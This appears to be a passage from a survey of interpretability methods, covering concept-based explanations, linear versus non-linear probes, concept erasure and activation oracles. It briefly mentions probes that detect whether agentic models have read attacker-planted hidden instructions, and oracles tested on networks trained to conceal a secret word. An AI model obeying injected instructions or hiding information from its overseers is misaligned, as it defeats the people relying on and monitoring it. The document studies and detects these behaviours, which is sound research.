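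Removing one concept at a time fails when concepts can stand in for each other. Suppose a network answers "ship" if it detects either a harbour or open sea, and a picture shows both. Erasing either concept alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither would appear to matter. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the answer when everything else is erased, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. In this example, {harbour} and {sea} are each enough to preserve the answer, and {harbour, sea} is the smallest set whose removal changes it.

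With $n$ concepts there are $2^n$ possible sets, and strictly checking even one can require trying every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce this check to a single run of $f_2$ by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. Erasing one concept can also change others that overlap with it, which is a harder problem. Canizales and colleagues take their concept directions from CLIP's text encoder, which they connect to the explained network with a linear map. An error in that map could also make the wrong concept look necessary.

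### Comparing predicted and actual effects

The most direct test changes a concept in the input, runs the whole network again, and compares the change in output with the change that the explanation predicted. If $x'$ is the input after the change, the actual effect is

$$f(x') - f(x).$$

$x'$ is hard to make because a picture or text with a different concept usually differs in other ways too. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, used short restaurant reviews that people had rewritten by hand. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead generate the texts from a known causal model. They specify which concepts influence which others, for example that gender influences education in job applications. GPT-4o then writes a text from the concept values, a fixed outline and a fixed description of the author. To change a concept, they set its new value, recompute the concepts that depend on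 it with the same random noise, and have GPT-4o write the text again. The three datasets cover job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work.

Toker and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Error distance measures how far the predicted effects are from the actual ones, where 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. If the actual effects are 0.3 for education and 0.1 for age, an explanation that predicts 0.9 and 0.2 orders them correctly even though it gets their sizes wrong.

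The best method searches for a similar text that already has the new concept value and compares the model's outputs for the two texts. Across five explained models, it had an error distance of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Erasing a concept from the activations with a linear method had an error distance of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46 on the symptom data, the only dataset where it was tested. A combination of TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which was used only to rank concepts overall, found just one of the three most influential concepts in each of the two listed examples.

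These results give reason for caution about linear concept methods, but they don't show that curved ones would do better, because Toker and colleagues didn't fit any curved maps to the explained models' activations. The winning method doesn't use those activations. It can predict the effect of changing a concept without showing where or how the model encodes the concept.

The ranking of methods also depends on how a benchmark's changed texts were written. On CEBaB, rewriting the review with a language model predicted effects better than searching for similar reviews, but on LIBERTy the order reversed. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits in CEBaB, which doesn't mean they can reproduce the process that generated the data.

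A faithful explanation should report a concept's effect on the model, which can differ from its known effect in the data. In the job applications, changing the applicant's age has an effect of 0.913 on the true rating but only 0.355 on GPT-4o's rating, so an explanation of GPT-4o should report the smaller effect. Similarly, an explanation of a bird classifier should leave out a wing colour that the classifier ignores.

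Testers still have to choose which effect to measure. In these applications, gender affects the true rating only through other concepts such as education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender therefore also changes those parts of the text, so a screening model that ignored gender could still show a gender effect. This effect measures how men and women would fare under the model. To find out whether the model itself responds to gender, the test has to hold education and experience fixed.

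## Do current large models need non-linear concept maps?

Detecting one named concept in a large language model usually doesn't require a non-linear map. In most comparisons published in 2026, non-linear probes did slightly better or somewhat worse than linear ones. Most evidence for curved maps so far comes from small image classifiers, so it may not apply to large language models. But large models contain structures that no single direction captures, and the most flexible maps now in use are themselves language models.

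### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a formal version. If an input has the concepts $C_1, \ldots, C_n$, each concept has a fixed vector, and the activation vector is their sum:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{emb}(C_i).$$

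Adding a concept then shifts the activations by the same vector in every context. This is a stronger condition than having an accurate linear probe, which only needs a flat boundary that separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

Zhang and McCoy argue that a plain sum is too simple, because it gives the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 the same activations. In their alternative, each item has a vector $f_i$, each position has a vector $r_i$, and the network adds up the products:

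$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i r_i^\top.$$

They tested this on small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the activations with an approximation of this form, the networks still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time. For simple sentences in three language models, the approximation explained more than 60% of the variance.

A linear map can still recover the number in second place from such a sum. Multiplying the sum by a vector whose inner product is 1 with the second position and 0 with the others leaves only $f_2$. But checking whether the first and last numbers are equal requires comparing two such readings, which no linear map can do for all pairs.

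### Linear readers inside a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which keep an activation vector for each token (a word or word fragment) and add every layer's output to it. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that this architecture makes linear representations necessary. Attention, which moves information between tokens, passes the vectors through a matrix, and another matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. If one of these matrices recovers a concept from the activation vector $h$ in every context, it computes $w \cdot h$ with the same weights $w$ each time, so the relevant information must lie along a fixed direction.

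The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, because it covers only features that a linear reader can decode, without establishing which features those are. Attention can also move a curved arrangement without decoding it, since a matrix turns a circle into an ellipse. Each transformer layer contains a small neural network, the MLP block, which can respond to concepts that have no flat boundary.

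They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the usual linear output. It reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. Activations read by a non-linear component can therefore be linearly readable, but they don't have to be. Both linear and non-linear components read the middle layers of a language model, so we can't tell from the architecture alone how those layers encode a concept.

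Saurez and colleagues also found some evidence of shared directions in LLaMA3-8B. They compared the vector for a name such as "France" with the vectors for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The name's vector was closer to those for descriptions of its own class than to those for other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), depending on the dataset.

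### How directions form and weaken

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, ask how well a concept's directions align across contexts during training. In their main example, they measure how the representation shifts from circle to square, once for red shapes and once for blue ones, and call the cosine similarity of the two shifts $\alpha$. Under the linear representation hypothesis, $\alpha = 1$.

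The value of $\alpha$ determines how well a probe for shape transfers from red pictures to blue ones. If $d$ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue pictures along the probe's direction, the error rate on blue pictures is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. With $d = 4\sigma$, the probe gets about 2% of blue pictures wrong when $\alpha = 1$, 16% when $\alpha = 0.5$, and 50% when $\alpha = 0$.

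For a simple network without non-linearities, they solve the whole course of training exactly. At the end,

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

$\nu_x$ compares how much the inputs vary with the particular combination of shape and colour to how much they vary with shape alone, and $\nu_y$ does the same for the training targets. If $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.16$, then $\alpha$ ends at 0.67. If the targets encode shape and colour separately, $\nu_y$ is 0 and the alignment becomes perfect whatever the inputs look like. In a deep image network, however, $\alpha$ rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

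Non-linearities are one reason for imperfect alignment. A unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the preactivation, and then applies a non-linear function to get its activation. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For ReLU and one S-shaped function, Yang and colleagues prove that alignment in very wide networks is weaker in the activations than in the preactivations. An example with two units shows how this can happen:

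| Picture | Preactivations | Activations after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Red circle | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before ReLU, the shift from circle to square is (2, 2) for both colours, so $\alpha = 1$. After ReLU, it is (2, 0) for red and (0, 2) for blue, so $\alpha = 0$. A probe fitted only to red pictures would use the first activation, which is 0 for every blue picture. But a linear probe fitted to both colours can separate squares from circles with the rule $h_1 + h_2 > 1$.

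When a linear probe fails in a new context, training it on more varied examples or reading from a different place in the model may fix the problem without a non-linear map. Yang and colleagues report that removing the non-linearities improved both alignment and the transfer of linear probes in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

Another remedy is to let the direction depend on the context. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, fit a shared direction $w_0$ and, for each context $z$, a correction $w_z$ at right angles to it. The concept counts as present when

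$$w_0 \cdot h + w_z \cdot h + b > 0.$$

In the example, the shared direction would be (1, 1), with corrections of (1, −1) for red and (−1, 1) for blue. One real task was to detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The two contexts were simple phrases and phrases containing a relative clause. They made the context a misleading clue by changing, between training and testing, how often it coincided with the concept. Under these shifts, their method detected concepts more accurately than the single-direction methods they compared it with.

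Such a map is linear within each context. If it also computes the context from the activations, the map as a whole is non-linear, but it is still much easier to inspect than a neural network.

### Othello and the choice of concept

The best-known case for non-linear probes in language models came from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong at the network's best layer. The network seemed to represent the board in a form that only a non-linear map could decode.

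A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, linear probes were right about 99% of the time in the later layers.

To see why the labels matter so much, let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when $m\,t = 1$, that is, when it is either "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. This puts the black discs in two opposite corners, like the striped animals. The new labels also suit the task better because they make the rules for a legal move the same for both players.

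Apparent non-linearity can therefore come from the concept the researchers chose. When a non-linear probe does much better than a linear one, it is worth looking for a different concept that a linear probe can read. The non-linear result was still correct, because the activations did contain the colour of every disc, and the non-linear probes showed this before anyone had found the better description. In other cases, a better description may not exist, or people may have no words for it.

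### Days, months and other curves

Some features seem to need more than one direction, however they are described. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. When they changed a model's position on the circle while it answered questions like "What is two days after Monday?", the answers changed accordingly, which is evidence that the models use the circles. A single direction couldn't represent the cycle of months because it would put January and December at opposite ends.

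Some concepts need only a linear map even when the activations lie on a circle. In the plane of a circle of months, a straight line can separate any single month, or any run of neighbouring months such as the summer, from the rest. It can't separate the months with 31 days, because they are scattered around the circle, and the best line classifies only eight of the twelve months correctly. This limit applies only within that plane, since a layer with thousands of units may also distinguish the months in other directions.

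In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a more complicated curve when they studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The curve winds through several dimensions and represents the number of characters in the current line. Separate linear probes could detect different line lengths, but a list of their directions would leave out the order of the lengths and how the model moves from one to the next. The curve helps describe how the values of a concept relate to each other, even if each value is easy to read linearly.

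### What linear erasure leaves behind

An accurate linear probe may also miss part of the information about a concept. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested this by erasing a concept and checking whether other classifiers could still predict it. They used GloVe, an older set of vectors for single words, with words labeled as leaning male or female. Before erasure, every classifier they tried, including the linear one, predicted the label with more than 99% accuracy.

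They then searched for and removed the direction whose loss would hurt a linear classifier most. A new linear classifier was right only 54% of the time, close to guessing. But a Gaussian kernel classifier still reached 96% accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97%.

For example, suppose male-leaning words have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2), and female-leaning words have (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first number separates the two groups perfectly. Removing it leaves 2 and −2 for the male-leaning words and 1 and −1 for the female-leaning words. No single threshold classifies more than three of these four values correctly, but their squares still separate the groups, since they are 4 for the male-leaning words and 1 for the female-leaning words.

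Ravfogel and colleagues therefore extended the erasure to kernels, the similarity measures behind concept activation regions. This mostly protected against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, whose accuracy fell to between 49% and 75% on average, but not against other classifiers. The small neural network recovered the label with 97% accuracy after every kind of erasure.

A linear map was enough to detect gender in these GloVe vectors but not to remove it, and even the kernel methods failed to remove it. After a linear intervention, a network could therefore still use the part of a concept that the edit left in place. GloVe is very different from a current large model, and each erasure removed only one dimension, but researchers have since found that concepts can similarly remain after erasure in language models.

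### Direct comparisons

In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) report that non-linear probes could still recover a persona from language models' activations after its subspace was removed. To find this subspace, they gave the models prompts with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as an assistant that uses emojis or one that responds only in Chinese. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new classifiers until accuracy was about to drop to chance. The removed directions together form the persona's subspace.

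To test the subspace, they strengthened or weakened the persona's part of the activations and scored the model's text. They repeated the extraction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a one-layer neural network as the probe. The range of control was similar with both probes, except that the neural network was about 50% better at amplifying the Chinese persona. This comparison is valuable because it measures an effect on the model's behaviour, not just probe accuracy. But it covers only one layer of one model, and one exception among several personas could be due to chance.

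Most other comparisons measure only prediction. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear and non-linear probes for detecting signs of misconceptions in frozen language models, using macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every class equal weight. With 565 examples, the non-linear probe scored lower than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, it scored higher in all 12, but by no more than 0.032. Some non-linear structure may therefore be detectable only with thousands of labels.

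Two further studies favour linear probes:

| Prediction | Measure | Linear probe | Non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has read hidden instructions planted by an attacker | Ranking accuracy in four layers (AUC) | 0.948 to 0.972 | 0.810 to 0.955 |
| How well the model will do on a problem | Correlation with the true value | 0.834 | 0.754 to 0.814 |
| How well the model will do on a problem | Average error | 0.124 | 0.117 to 0.154 |

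The first row comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) and the other two from *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which tested seven neural networks of different sizes. The first study trained all probes for ten rounds at the same learning rate, which may have suited the linear ones better. These results show that a non-linear probe is often not worth the extra work, but they don't rule out non-linear structure in the activations.

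An improvement from a non-linear probe can also be misleading. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examines how CLIP represents spatial relations in captions. In an early layer, a non-linear probe raised the score for spatial information to 0.214. But the same probe scored 0.218 on a plain list of the caption's words, so CLIP had added nothing that the probe couldn't get from the words alone. In the tenth layer, the non-linear probe no longer had an advantage.

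The same doubt applies to a result in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026). They gave models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room, such as a right turn of 270 degrees followed by a left turn of 90, and probed for the direction the person was facing. In preliminary tests, non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones. Part of this gain may come from the non-linear probes adding up the turns themselves, since linear probes could read each turn's size and direction with over 99% accuracy in most layers.

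Linear and non-linear probes led to the same conclusions. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B encoded the direction better than the text-only LLaMA2-7B, and accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last 8. A linear probe is enough for comparing models or layers in this case, even if it underestimates the information each contains.

Polynomial probes, which lie between linear maps and neural networks, are less common. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) fits polynomials of degree 2 to 7 in GPT-2 small, but these predict the non-linear part of a layer's output rather than a concept. Lee and Kondor's quadratic maps predicted a concept, subject-verb agreement, but the maps computed it themselves.

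### Decoders that answer in plain language

A far more flexible kind of non-linear map is a language model that takes activation vectors as input and answers questions about them. One map of this kind can cover any concept that someone can put into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the explained network and train it further for this purpose. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and one placeholder for each activation vector. At the placeholder for vector $v_i$, they change the oracle's own activation $h_i$ in an early layer to

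$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The scaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, but it discards their length. The oracle couldn't detect a concept that made a vector longer without changing its direction.

The training set has about a million examples from three tasks:

- answering questions about the instructions that the explained network received
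- answering yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets
- predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations

The third task needs no human labels, so the method combines multi-task learning with unlabelled text. This seems to help, since replacing some of the labelled examples with examples from the third task, while keeping the total at 400,000, improved most of the results for Qwen3-8B.

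The main tests used networks trained to hide something. In one test, the network outputs hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the network's internals. On all four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the earlier methods that use internals. On three, they also matched or beat the best other method of any kind.

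Even so, at 21% accuracy, the oracle was wrong about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrongly and answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers are plain sentences that don't show how certain they are, so a user can't tell a guess from a clear reading.

The objection that a flexible map may compute the answer itself is especially serious for an oracle with billions of parameters. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the risk of text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and then answers the question by reading that text, as any language model could.

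Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles do more than text inversion by asking about facts that weren't in the text. They trained the explained networks on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them prompts containing only a name. The oracle wasn't trained on the biographies, so it could learn a person's favourite food only from the activations. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore recovered some information that text inversion can't supply, but they missed most of the facts.

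In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the method doesn't need questions with known answers. The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The method resembles reverse predictivity, but uses a written description instead of a list of factors.

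Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every detail in a description is true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

The second model also lets researchers intervene by editing the description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words, converted both versions back into activation vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.
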